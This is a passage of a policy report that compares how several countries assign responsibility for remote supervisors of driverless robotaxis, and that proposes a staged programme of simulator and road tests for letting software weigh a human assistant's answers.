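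Germany's amended Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in specified operating areas since July 28, 2021, according to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2021). A natural person must still act as *technical supervisor* and be able to intervene in an emergency, according to *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021), a guide by the law firm Luther.

The Act sets out how the car and the supervisor share a decision. If the centre line in the street with the cones is solid, the car can pass only by breaking a traffic rule. It must first put itself in a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data she needs to judge it. She may approve the manoeuvre only if it wouldn't endanger traffic and the data allow her to assess the situation. If she specifies a manoeuvre herself, the car must check it and refuse it if it would endanger anyone.

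The supervisor must also be able to switch off the autonomous driving function at any time. While the bill was in parliament, a Bundestag committee extended this power to the vehicle's occupants. Passengers in Germany therefore have a legal right to this control, which American companies can choose whether to provide.

If the supervisor wrongly approves a manoeuvre and the car injures someone, the car's *keeper*, usually the company running the service, must pay compensation whether or not it was at fault. The supervisor can also be personally liable if she was negligent, and in a serious case could be prosecuted for causing injury. The keeper must take out liability insurance that covers compensation she owes, but this does not protect her from prosecution.

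German law therefore exposes the person in the control room to more blame than British law is likely to, but it also gives her real authority. The 2022 implementing regulation, as first issued, required her to have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification, a driving licence for the type of vehicle, and training from the manufacturer. These requirements make it fairer to hold her responsible, though a good engineer can still misjudge a blurred picture. They also make it expensive to hire hundreds of supervisors.

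Germany regulates remote driving separately. A trial regulation has allowed it since December 2025 and treats the person steering as the driver.

### France: one party instructs and another carries out

In France, the ADS carries out manoeuvres that a remote operator orders or approves, which makes it harder to determine who is responsible for a wrong instruction. Under a 2021 ordinance, the manufacturer can be criminally responsible for a negligent death or injury while the ADS is driving within its conditions of use, but only if the manufacturer was at fault. If the ADS was following a remote operator's instruction, the fault may lie with the operator, the company that trained them, or the engineers who let the car accept the instruction.

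France's 1985 traffic accident law entitles injured pedestrians to compensation from the vehicle's insurer in almost every case, so they don't have to wait for a decision on who controlled the vehicle.

### The United States: the car is federal and the driver is local

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles, and states regulate drivers. NHTSA sets safety standards for cars and can make a company recall defective software. States write the traffic rules, license drivers and decide most questions of liability. This division doesn't clearly cover remote assistants. NHTSA can treat software that accepts bad advice as a defect, but it doesn't license the person who gave the advice, and no federal rule sets qualifications for the job.

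States differ on who counts as the driver when no human is driving. Florida's statute deems the ADS to be the operator when it is engaged. The passenger is therefore not driving, but the ADS can't pay a fine, so somebody still has to decide which company pays it. Koopman's Oklahoma example, in which nobody is held responsible for a death, depends on a law of this kind.

Texas avoids part of this problem with a 2017 law that treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic rules, whether or not the owner is in the car. In the Austin school bus case, that seems to make the company the operator, not the agent in Michigan. A 2025 state law requires companies to get state authorisation for driverless commercial services and allows the state to suspend that authorisation.

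Neither approach settles who pays after a crash. An injured person can still sue the company for negligence or a defective product, and a court may then have to examine the prompt, the training and the software.

#### California's rules for remote staff

California adopted new rules in April 2026. They are the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing and deployment in 2018, according to a hearing paper from the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

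The definitions matter most for remote staff. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the testing rules, counts anyone who performs even part of the driving task in real time as a remote driver. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV changed its definitions of remote drivers and assistants to match SAE International's after companies complained that the earlier proposals departed from industry standards. It didn't adopt a test like Koopman's, which depends on whether the person's decision could hurt someone. An agent who wrongly says that a school bus isn't signalling would therefore count as an assistant in California, even if the mistake could hurt someone.

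The draft set stricter requirements for remote drivers than for assistants. A remote driver needed a state permit, a licence held for three years, and no convictions for drunk driving in the past ten years. An assistant needed a valid driving licence and training for each type of request, and the draft didn't specify which country had to issue the licence. Both had to be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its path. California DMV's adopted *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the testing rules on remote staff to commercial robotaxis too.

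Since July 1, 2026, companies have also had to certify that an emergency official can, within 30 seconds, reach someone who knows the car's situation. That person must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If officials send a digital order to clear an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

In California, a company must certify that its software is designed to obey traffic law except when breaking it is necessary for the safety of people in the car or on the road. The software can make that exception itself, while a German car has to stop and get a person's approval. California's approach is better when a car has half a second to swerve across a line, but Germany's is better for the cones, because there is time to ask and the software may be wrong about whether the exception applies.

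#### Citations without a driver

A driverless car has no driver to ticket. Under new California rules, a police officer who sees one break a traffic rule can instead issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the manufacturer. Officers have been able to do this since July 1, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech.

If a remote assistant's advice caused the violation, the notice still goes to the manufacturer. That is fair, because the company chose both the assistant and how the car uses her answers. But the notice doesn't itself impose a fine, so its effect depends on what the DMV does next.

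Short of suspending a permit, the DMV can limit the number of cars, their hours, or the roads they use. On November 11, 2026, for example, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It can also require a test driver or other staff to be in the car, so a company that removed its safety drivers could have to put them back.

The weak point is record-keeping. California requires a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and companies must keep the data for three years. A similar rule would be little help in a case like Austin's, where the robotaxi didn't hit anything, because it wouldn't have required the company to save the recording. Sensor data also wouldn't show what question the assistant received or how much her answer changed the software's decision.

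#### What Congress has proposed

Several bills introduced in 2026 would change this division of authority. The SELF DRIVE Act would set federal standards for automated vehicles and override state restrictions, and it advanced in the House Energy and Commerce Committee by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. Companies would have to write a *safety case*, a structured argument that their vehicle is safe. But as introduced, the bill didn't require the government to verify that argument, according to a truckers' association quoted in Land Line's *Don’t take the driverless trucking company’s word for it, OOIDA says* (2026). If Congress overrode state rules without replacing California's requirements for remote staff, the public could have less protection than it does now.

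Another bill assigns the driver's duties more directly, but only for trucks. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the text released in May would give the manufacturer of a Level 4 truck the duties a human driver has for the real-time driving task. The bill leaves liability after a crash to the courts. Remote staff who perform the driving task would need a commercial driving licence and have to work in the United States or its territories. A remote assistant who only answers questions might fall outside these requirements, even if the answer could cause a crash.

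A third proposal would set national standards to stop automated vehicles from impeding emergency operations. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the bill in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

### China: a safety officer for every three cars

China's 2023 national trial guidelines put more emphasis on staffing. They require most automated taxis to carry a safety officer. Fully driverless taxis may use remote officers instead, with each officer limited to three cars, though China's newer rules may change that.

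The guidelines specify who must be available, but local law can determine who is responsible for a violation. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation is the clearest example. If the car has a driver, the police hold the driver responsible. If a fully automated car breaks a rule with no driver on board, they hold its owner or manager responsible. The owner or manager also pays compensation when the car is at fault, and can then seek the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

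In Shenzhen, the company running the taxi would therefore normally be liable for a remote officer's bad advice. The result in Texas is similar, although a Chinese company has to employ far more people. Having one officer for every three cars could make it easier to blame an individual employee, because the officer's job is to supervise the cars and not just to respond to requests for help.

### The laws side by side

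The table compares the arrangements for a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. "Answers" covers compensation as well as fines and other official action. Different parties may be responsible for each.

| Place | Who must be able to intervene | Who answers for a violation or crash | What must be recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (planned regime) | The licensed operator must detect and respond to problems; regulations will set the details | The self-driving entity and the operator; the insurer pays the injured first | Regulations will set what companies collect and share |
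| Germany | A technical supervisor, who can approve manoeuvres and switch the system off; occupants can also switch it off | The keeper pays compensation; the supervisor is liable if negligent | Times of approvals, commands sent to the car, position, speed, and the delay on the data link, among other things |
| France | A remote operator, where the service's safety depends on one | The manufacturer, if at fault, for a negligent death or injury; the insurer pays the injured | Data showing whether the ADS was driving |
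| California | Remote staff who can immobilise the car or move it as an emergency official directs | The manufacturer receives the notice; courts decide compensation | At least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, kept for three years |
| Texas | State law doesn't require a person to supervise the driving | The owner of the ADS, for traffic rules; courts decide compensation | The car must carry a recording device |
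| Florida | A fully driverless car needs no person on board to take over | The ADS counts as the operator; courts decide compensation | Federal crash reporting applies |
| China (national guidelines, with Shenzhen for liability) | A safety officer on board, or a remote one for up to three driverless taxis | The owner or manager, when no driver is on board | At least 90 seconds of data before a crash or a failure of the system |

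The records Germany requires would be the most useful for a case like Austin's. They would show when the supervisor approved the manoeuvre, what she sent to the car, and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture. The car must also save data when the supervisor intervenes or when it nearly crashes, so investigators have records even without a collision.

### Whether a weighted rule would fit

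None of these laws was written with weighted co-decision in mind. Whether they would permit it depends mostly on what the human contributes.

Under Britain's Act, a car drives "autonomously" only if its equipment, not an individual, controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A stopped car would probably still meet both conditions while a remote assistant answers a question about it. If she answers "no" when asked whether a bus is signalling, the software's estimate of that probability might fall from 80 to 17 per cent, but the software still decides whether to move.

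Shared steering would probably fail the first condition, because the person controls part of the car's motion. A rule that counts a safety driver's inaction as evidence that the road is clear would fail the second, because her inaction is evidence only if she is watching and ready to brake. The car could still have a safety driver, but in law it wouldn't be driving itself, and she would normally have a driver's responsibilities. In Britain, a car also wouldn't legally be driving itself if a remote officer, like those used in China, watched the road in order to intervene immediately.

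Germany's procedure is already a joint decision, but the car and its supervisor each have a veto rather than a weighted vote. When the car needs approval, it can't proceed if the supervisor refuses, and it can't carry out a manoeuvre she specifies if doing so would endanger someone. Neither side's confidence, however high, can override the other's veto. A company could use weights to make the car more cautious after she approves, for example by having it look again before it moves, but it couldn't let strong evidence from the cameras outweigh her refusal.

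A weighted rule is similarly hard to fit with French law, because an operator's instruction loses its purpose if the software can treat it as only a small change in a probability. The rule would fit better where the operator reports a fact, such as what a bus's lights are doing, than where she orders a manoeuvre.

American state law leaves more room for weighted joint decisions. In Texas, the owner of the automated driving system is responsible for a traffic violation however much weight the software gave to a remote assistant's answer. California's rules would also allow the software to weigh the assistant's answer, as long as officials could still get the car to stop or move when necessary. But if a remote person's steering commands were blended with the software's, she would be performing part of the driving task in real time and would have to meet the requirements for a remote driver.

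A company could therefore introduce weighted co-decision most easily where the law holds the company responsible and doesn't specify how the car reaches its decisions. Regulators there can easily tell whom to fine, but the law doesn't ensure that anyone can explain the car's decision. Even Germany's records, which include the supervisor's commands, need not show how much weight the software gave them. A regulator that allowed weighted decisions would have to require logs of the weights and the software's estimates before and after the human answered, for every traffic violation, not only for crashes.

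## How a weighted co-decision system could be tested

A regulator deciding whether to allow a weighted rule would need evidence that it makes safer decisions than simpler arrangements. No company is publicly known to have tested such a rule on a robotaxi. Researchers have tested parts of the idea separately, mostly in simulators with small groups of volunteers. The three-stage programme proposed here starts with recorded scenes, then uses a simulator with real operators, and only then moves to public roads.

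### What to settle before the first test

The company should write down what the rule does before testing it. Otherwise it can adjust the rule afterwards to suit the results. Research offers few ready answers. Wang and colleagues list how to divide authority, and how the driver and the automation should judge each other's trustworthiness, among their field's open questions.

The company first has to specify which decisions are joint, who may veto them, and whether a veto can stop the car from leaving a dangerous spot. A good start is a single question that comes up while the car is stopped, such as whether a school bus is signalling. Braking and steering would stay with the software.

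The system also needs a plan for when no answer comes. Tandon and colleagues found that in many of the stranded-car cases they collected, first responders had to reach remote staff or switch off the self-driving by hand. Instead, the system could pass the question to another assistant after 20 seconds. After 60 seconds, the car could move to the kerb by itself if it can do so safely, and the company could send an employee if it can't. Tandon and colleagues also want guidance that the car can interpret unambiguously. For the bus, the assistant could choose between "signals on", "signals off" and "can't tell", which would avoid the double question that the agent in Austin received.

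Finally, the record should show who approved the ratio for how much worse a wrongful pass is than a needless wait, and when. If the company changes the ratio after seeing the results, it should run the comparison again on new scenes.

### Stage one: recorded scenes

In the first stage, testers collect recordings of stops where reviewers can establish what was there. The software gives its estimate for each scene, and a trained assistant answers without seeing that estimate. The testers then apply five rules to the same judgements. The table shows invented results for 10,000 scenes with a bus's signals on and 10,000 with them off. The scoring counts each wrongful pass as 1,000 needless waits.

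| Rule | When the car passes the bus | Wrongful passes | Needless waits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car alone | The software puts the chance of active signals below 0.1 per cent | 20 | 1,500 | 21,500 |
| Human alone | The assistant says the signals are off | 500 | 200 | 500,200 |
| Car with advice | The software is confident they are off, or it is unsure and the assistant says they are off | 120 | 250 | 120,250 |
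| Veto | The software's best guess and the assistant both say they are off | 10 | 494 | 10,494 |
| Weighted rule | The combined chance of active signals is below 0.1 per cent | 8 | 430 | 8,430 |

When the car decides alone, it has to use the same cost ratio as the weighted rule. If it followed its best guess instead, the weighted rule could perform better by being more cautious, even if the assistant's answers added nothing.

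The weighted rule scores best here, but it made only two fewer wrongful passes than the veto. Both rules faced the same scenes, so only the scenes where they disagreed can help show which is safer. If they disagreed in six scenes with the signals on, and the weighted rule was right in four, a coin toss would do at least that well about a third of the time. These results therefore show that weighting saves some waiting, but not that it is safer than a veto.

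The choice of scenes can also change the result. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish tests for finding faults from tests for estimating how often a system will fail (*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, 2025). Deliberately difficult scenes help find faults. To estimate a failure rate, testers have to sample scenes in proportion to how often they occur on the road, or correct for the difference.

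Suppose a rule fails in 1 of 100 scenes with low sun and 1 of 10,000 clear ones. A test set with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of about 1 in 200. If low sun affects only 2 per cent of real scenes, the rate on the road is about 1 in 3,400. The company needs both a test set with equal numbers and one that matches real driving, and it should reserve some scenes for testing that nobody used to set the weights.

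#### Why a recording can't answer back

A recording shows how other people responded to the car's original decision. If the new rule makes a different decision, the recording does not show how they would have responded.

Suppose a robotaxi waited behind some cones for ten seconds while an oncoming cyclist rode past. Under another rule, the car might have pulled out after three seconds, and the cyclist might have braked, swerved or shouted. A simple replay keeps her on her recorded path, so it would show a crash she might have avoided, or miss one she would have caused by swerving.

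In *DriveE2E* (2025), a set of driving tests built from real traffic, the software under test can choose its own path and receives new simulated images as it moves, but the other road users keep to their recorded paths whatever the software does. *CriticalScenes* (2026) describes a related limit of comparing software's planned path with what an expert driver did. A path that looks reasonable in a recording may turn out differently once the software has to keep replanning as the scene changes.

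*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a partial remedy, a method between replay and full simulation. Its results correlated strongly with those of interactive simulation across 83 driving planners. The study did not test disagreements between a person and a car, so the method is worth trying, but simulator tests would still be needed.

Replay is much better for questions of fact. The robotaxi's next move doesn't affect whether a bus's lights were flashing. Stage one can therefore test how well a rule pools judgements about the bus, but it provides weak evidence about whether the car should pull out past the cones.

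### Stage two: a simulator with real operators

The next stage puts trained remote assistants at their usual screens, with simulated cars and road users that react. Its purpose is to find out what happens when something goes wrong, so the testers introduce five problems on purpose:

- **Wrong advice.** The testers sometimes replace an assistant's correct answer with a wrong one before it reaches the car.
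- **Wrong machine estimates.** The software reports that a signalling bus is probably inactive, or offers a path through a closed lane.
- **Delay.** The picture is several seconds old when the assistant sees it.
- **Lost video.** One camera or the whole picture fails before she has answered.
- **Simultaneous requests.** Several cars ask for help at once.

Testing each problem separately, every pair of problems, and a normal shift would take 16 conditions. The pairs matter because real problems occur together. In the San Francisco power cut, for example, dark traffic signals produced unusual scenes and a queue of requests at the same time.

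Researchers have already tried the version with simultaneous requests. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide one to four simulated cars through roadworks, with 120 seconds to deal with all of them. With more cars, participants missed more requests and left cars waiting longer. Their average workload score rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four, on a 20-point scale.

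Workload also depended on how participants gave instructions. It averaged 6.1 when they picked a path the system offered and 9.7 when they drew one with the mouse. But offering a path could make it easier to approve a bad one, and the experiment measured how well people guided the cars, not whether they caught the system's mistakes. The participants were also young novices, and Colley and colleagues deliberately left out network delay. A robotaxi company would need to repeat the experiment with its own staff and include the problems above.

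Earlier experiments have also planted machine errors. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of experiments with automated assistants, describes six in which people judged the automation's proposals. In one, participants checked plans for a drone mission for violations of a list of constraints. Huang and colleagues tested shared control with degraded automation, which could, for instance, give a faulty steering command. They noted that most earlier work on shared control assumed the automation was more reliable than the driver. A test based on that assumption can't show whether it is worth giving the human a share of the decision.

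A simulator can also mislead the testers. In *RECAST* (2026), the same driving software got different safety results depending on how the simulator drew the other vehicles. The testers should therefore compare the weighted rule with the veto under at least two ways of drawing the vehicles. If the weighted rule does better in only one, its advantage depends on the graphics.

#### What to measure

A single accuracy score would hide the differences that matter, so the testers need at least six measures.

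| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acceptance | The car carries out a decision that puts someone in danger |
| Unsafe rejection | The car refuses a move that safety required, such as clearing the way for an ambulance |
| Needless stop | The car waits when it could have gone, and only time is lost |
| Time to decision | Seconds from the request to the car's decision, including the slowest cases |
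| Workload | Operators' ratings of mental, physical and time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance |
| Calibration | Whether events that the rule gives a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time |

Workload needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* notes that too few requests in a shift could also reduce vigilance, and that it matters how a new request reaches an operator who is busy with another. A simulator session with frequent emergencies would not test for reduced vigilance from too few requests, so some sessions should last a whole shift and include few requests.

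Calibration matters most near the 0.1 per cent limit for releasing the car, but it is also hardest to check there. Among 1,000 scenes that the rule rated at exactly 0.1 per cent, about one should have active signals, and finding none or two would prove little. Among 12,000 such scenes, about 12 should have active signals, so finding 30 would show that the rule's estimates were far too low.

### The 2024 study of shared steering

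The study by Marcano and colleagues, whose system resists a driver's dangerous steering, shows how testers can count such outcomes. The researchers compared driving with and without this shared steering, using eight volunteers in a moving simulator. In one manoeuvre, the volunteers tried to overtake a slow lorry and met an oncoming vehicle. In the other, a motorcycle came into their lane while they were driving at 105 km/h.

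| Manoeuvre | Outcome | Without shared steering | With shared steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Near misses | 26 of 46 events | 13 of 41 events |
| Overtaking | Car left the road completely | 0 | 1 |
| Avoiding the motorcycle | Crashes | 7 of 72 events | 2 of 81 events |
| Avoiding the motorcycle | Near misses | 28 of 72 events | 16 of 81 events |
| Avoiding the motorcycle | Car left the road completely | 1 | 0 |

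Shared steering roughly halved the rate of near misses in both manoeuvres, and drivers returning from an attempted overtake had significantly more time before a possible collision. But the distance they kept from the motorcycle did not differ significantly. Volunteers found driving with the support more useful than driving without it, but no more satisfying. Some disliked its sudden intervention, even though they wanted it in an emergency.

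The study had only eight volunteers, and each repeated the same manoeuvre several times. Both crashes with shared steering involved the same volunteer, so a slightly different group might have had none or several. The road departure during overtaking also deserves more attention than a single event usually gets, because a system meant to correct the driver should keep the car on the road.

A larger problem is that the study did not test the automation steering alone, so it can't show whether the volunteers added anything. It also included no deliberate mistakes by the automation, so it tested only whether a correct machine can help a mistaken driver. A weighted rule also has to let the driver correct the machine's mistakes.

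### How many trials are enough

Even a test with no failures leaves some doubt about the risk. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule. If nothing has gone wrong in n operations, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n.

The rule follows from the chance of a clean record. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. In the school bus example, an assistant's "no" could release the car only if she missed at most about one in 4,000 active signals:

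n ≈ 3 ÷ (1/4,000) = 12,000

Only scenes with active signals count towards the 12,000. If a quarter of the test scenes have them, the company needs 48,000 scenes. At 30 seconds each, that is 400 hours of work, or one working day for each of 50 assistants. This is manageable for one question, but the company would need another 12,000 clean trials to reach the same limit for darkness, and 12,000 more for heavy rain.

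The test is also strict, since a single miss raises the number of trials needed to about 19,000. An assistant who misses 5 per cent of signals would probably fail within the first 20 active scenes, so it makes more sense to test the joint decision than the assistant's answers alone.

A company could cheat by starting again after every failure and reporting only the clean run. A system that fails on average once in 4,000 trials has a 5 per cent chance of completing 12,000 without a failure. In 14 attempts, it would have a better than even chance of doing so at least once. The company should therefore fix the number of trials in advance and publish every attempt. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody has settled when scenario tests may stop, which makes it more important to commit to a number beforehand.

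#### Repeated scenes and watchful operators

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial is independent. Suppose the company has only 300 recordings and shows each one 40 times. If results from the same recording have a correlation of just 0.1, the 12,000 trials provide about as much information as 12,000 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.1), or 2,450 independent ones. Even with no failures, the company could then conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 800. Using different assistants doesn't solve this, because the same recording may be easy for all of them.

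People also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. An assistant may study each picture longer than she would on an ordinary night, and if one scene in four contains a signalling bus, she will look for one. Airport security has faced this problem for years, and most airports insert images of fake bombs, guns and knives into X-ray pictures of real luggage, partly because people miss rare items more often than common ones.

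Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested how well projecting fake threats into X-ray images works, using 83 professional screeners. About one fake in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Fakes at odd angles were easier to spot. The researchers estimate that without that clue, the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8 per cent instead of 11.7.

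They consider the effect small, which is true for an airport checking its staff, but a difference of 1.1 percentage points is 44 times the miss rate of 1 in 4,000 that the robotaxi company wants to demonstrate. Mixing test scenes into an ordinary shift would still be better than an announced exam, provided no real car is waiting for the answer. Staff should know that there will be test scenes, but not when they will appear.

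A software update can also break the assumption of a constant failure rate, as Zhao and colleagues note, so 12,000 clean trials on one release don't automatically apply to the next. The company can still reuse the assistants' recorded answers by running the new software on the old scenes and combining its estimates with those answers. It would need fresh answers if it reworded the question or if the new software began sending them questions about different kinds of scene.

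### What the logs must contain

The company can compare rules only if it records enough about every decision. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes an ideal log for software that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The log would include the software version, the sensor data behind each decision, and conditions such as road type and weather.

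A joint decision needs more. Besides the software's estimates, the assistant's answer, the weights and the outcome, the log should contain:

- the exact question, the pictures the assistant saw, and when the cameras took them
- how long she took to answer, and whether she could choose "can't tell"
- the cost ratio and who approved it
- what the other four rules would have done

The log has to record each kind of mistake separately. Salako and Muhammad give an invented example with four errors in 50,000 decisions: two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four errors" could equally describe four needless stops or four wrongful passes. If a wrongful pass counts 1,000 times as much as a needless stop, the weighted total could be anywhere from 4 to 4,000. Salako and Muhammad show that such coarse records can support dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor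 tries to use them cautiously.

If the rule stops the car and nobody is hurt, that doesn't show the stop was necessary. Reviewers have to use data from before the stop to estimate what would have happened if the car had kept going, and the estimate depends on their model. They should label these results as estimates and count them separately from cases where the outcome was observed.

### Stage three: from a silent test to public roads

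In the last stage, the weighted rule first runs in a live fleet without controlling the cars. It receives the same estimates and answers as the existing system and records what it would have done. This test exposes the rule to ordinary streets without adding to anyone's risk, but it can't show how assistants would behave once they knew that the software was weighing their answers. They might look less carefully if they expected the car to catch their mistakes.

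The next tests would put the rule in control of real cars on closed roads. In *Trajectory Guidance*, Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2024) had a remote operator guide a prototype robotaxi around an improvised construction site on a German test track, in a simulated taxi service with passengers on board. A company could build a similar site, put a dummy behind the cones, and give the car and the operator conflicting information, but it should not carry passengers in these tests.

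The rule should control cars on public roads only after that, and with a safety driver at the wheel. The company should keep automatic emergency braking on and monitor the driver's attention, because in Tempe, Uber had relied on a distracted driver in place of other protections.

These are proposed conditions for halting each step:

| Step | Halt the test if |
|---|---|
| Recorded scenes | The weighted rule makes more unsafe decisions than the veto, or testers can't reproduce its decisions from the log |
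| Simulator | The car accepts planted wrong advice more often than the limit set beforehand, or requests go unanswered past their deadline |
| Silent test | The rule would have released a car into a confirmed danger, or a software update upsets its calibration |
| Closed roads | The car hits a dummy, or moves on an answer based on an outdated picture |
| Public roads | Anyone is injured, or the safety driver has to correct an unsafe acceptance |

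The company should resume testing only after someone outside the project has reviewed the cause. If it then changes the rule, it should go back to testing on recorded scenes.

A company can add cars as evidence of safety accumulates. Salako and Muhammad mention an approach that uses earlier safe driving to decide how large each step of a deployment can be. A simple version would use the 3/n limit. After 3,000 joint decisions without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, so the company could allow 1,000 more decisions before its next review and expect at most one failure even at that rate. The calculation assumes that the next thousand decisions will resemble the earlier ones, so it doesn't cover a move to a new city.

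### Ethical tests

A rule can pass all of these tests and still treat people unfairly, for example by moving risk from passengers to pedestrians. To check for this, the testers should count near misses separately for each group. If near misses with pedestrians rise from 10 to 14, the sample is too small to tell whether the increase is due to chance. The company can't dismiss the increase on that basis, and should collect more scenes with pedestrians before it continues.

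The company should also test whether assistants can refuse to answer. In some simulator sessions, testers should show them pictures that nobody could judge, so that "can't tell" is the right answer. If assistants guess anyway, the company should find out why. It should also check whether assistants who often refuse later get worse pay, ratings or shifts than their colleagues. Someone other than the assistants' manager should ask them whether they felt free to refuse, and keep their answers anonymous.

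To test whether people can trace the decisions, an outside investigator could pick 100 at random and use the logs to work out what each party contributed and whether a different answer from that party would have changed the outcome. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, concludes from simulator experiments that data on behaviour can capture parts of tracking, but that tracing can't be inferred from behaviour alone. The investigator should therefore also interview the person responsible for the rule and ask her to predict what it will do in scenes she hasn't seen. If she can't, her approval is weak evidence that she understood the rule.

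The last test is whether the people affected accept the cost ratio. Few parents could say what they think of 1,000 to 1, so the company or regulator should explain it in practical terms, such as how many minutes of waiting would be justified to avoid one wrongful pass. It should also show cyclists, bus drivers and ambulance crews how the ratio would affect them. These groups won't all agree, so the testers can rerun the recorded scenes with every ratio that a substantial group considers reasonable and see whether the best rule changes. If it does, the choice between rules is partly political, and the regulator should make it in public.

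### When to abandon weighting

The clearest reason to give up on a weighted rule would be that it does no better on new scenes than the veto, which is simpler. If the software alone does as well as either, the company should stop asking people that question.

A designer should also abandon the weighted system if the human and the software mostly fail in the same scenes, if the weights work in Phoenix but not in Austin, or if they need resetting after every software release. A company could remeasure the weights each time, but its cars would be driving on outdated ones until it had finished.

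Even if total mistakes fall, the project should end if tests confirm an increased risk to pedestrians, if investigators can't explain the decisions, or if assistants look less carefully because they know the software will weigh their answers. The designer might fix the last problem by hiding the weights, but then assistants wouldn't know how much their warnings count.

The company could drop the weights and still keep the human assistant. The same tests would show which kinds of question an assistant answers better than the software. The company could then divide the questions between them and let either one veto moving the car.
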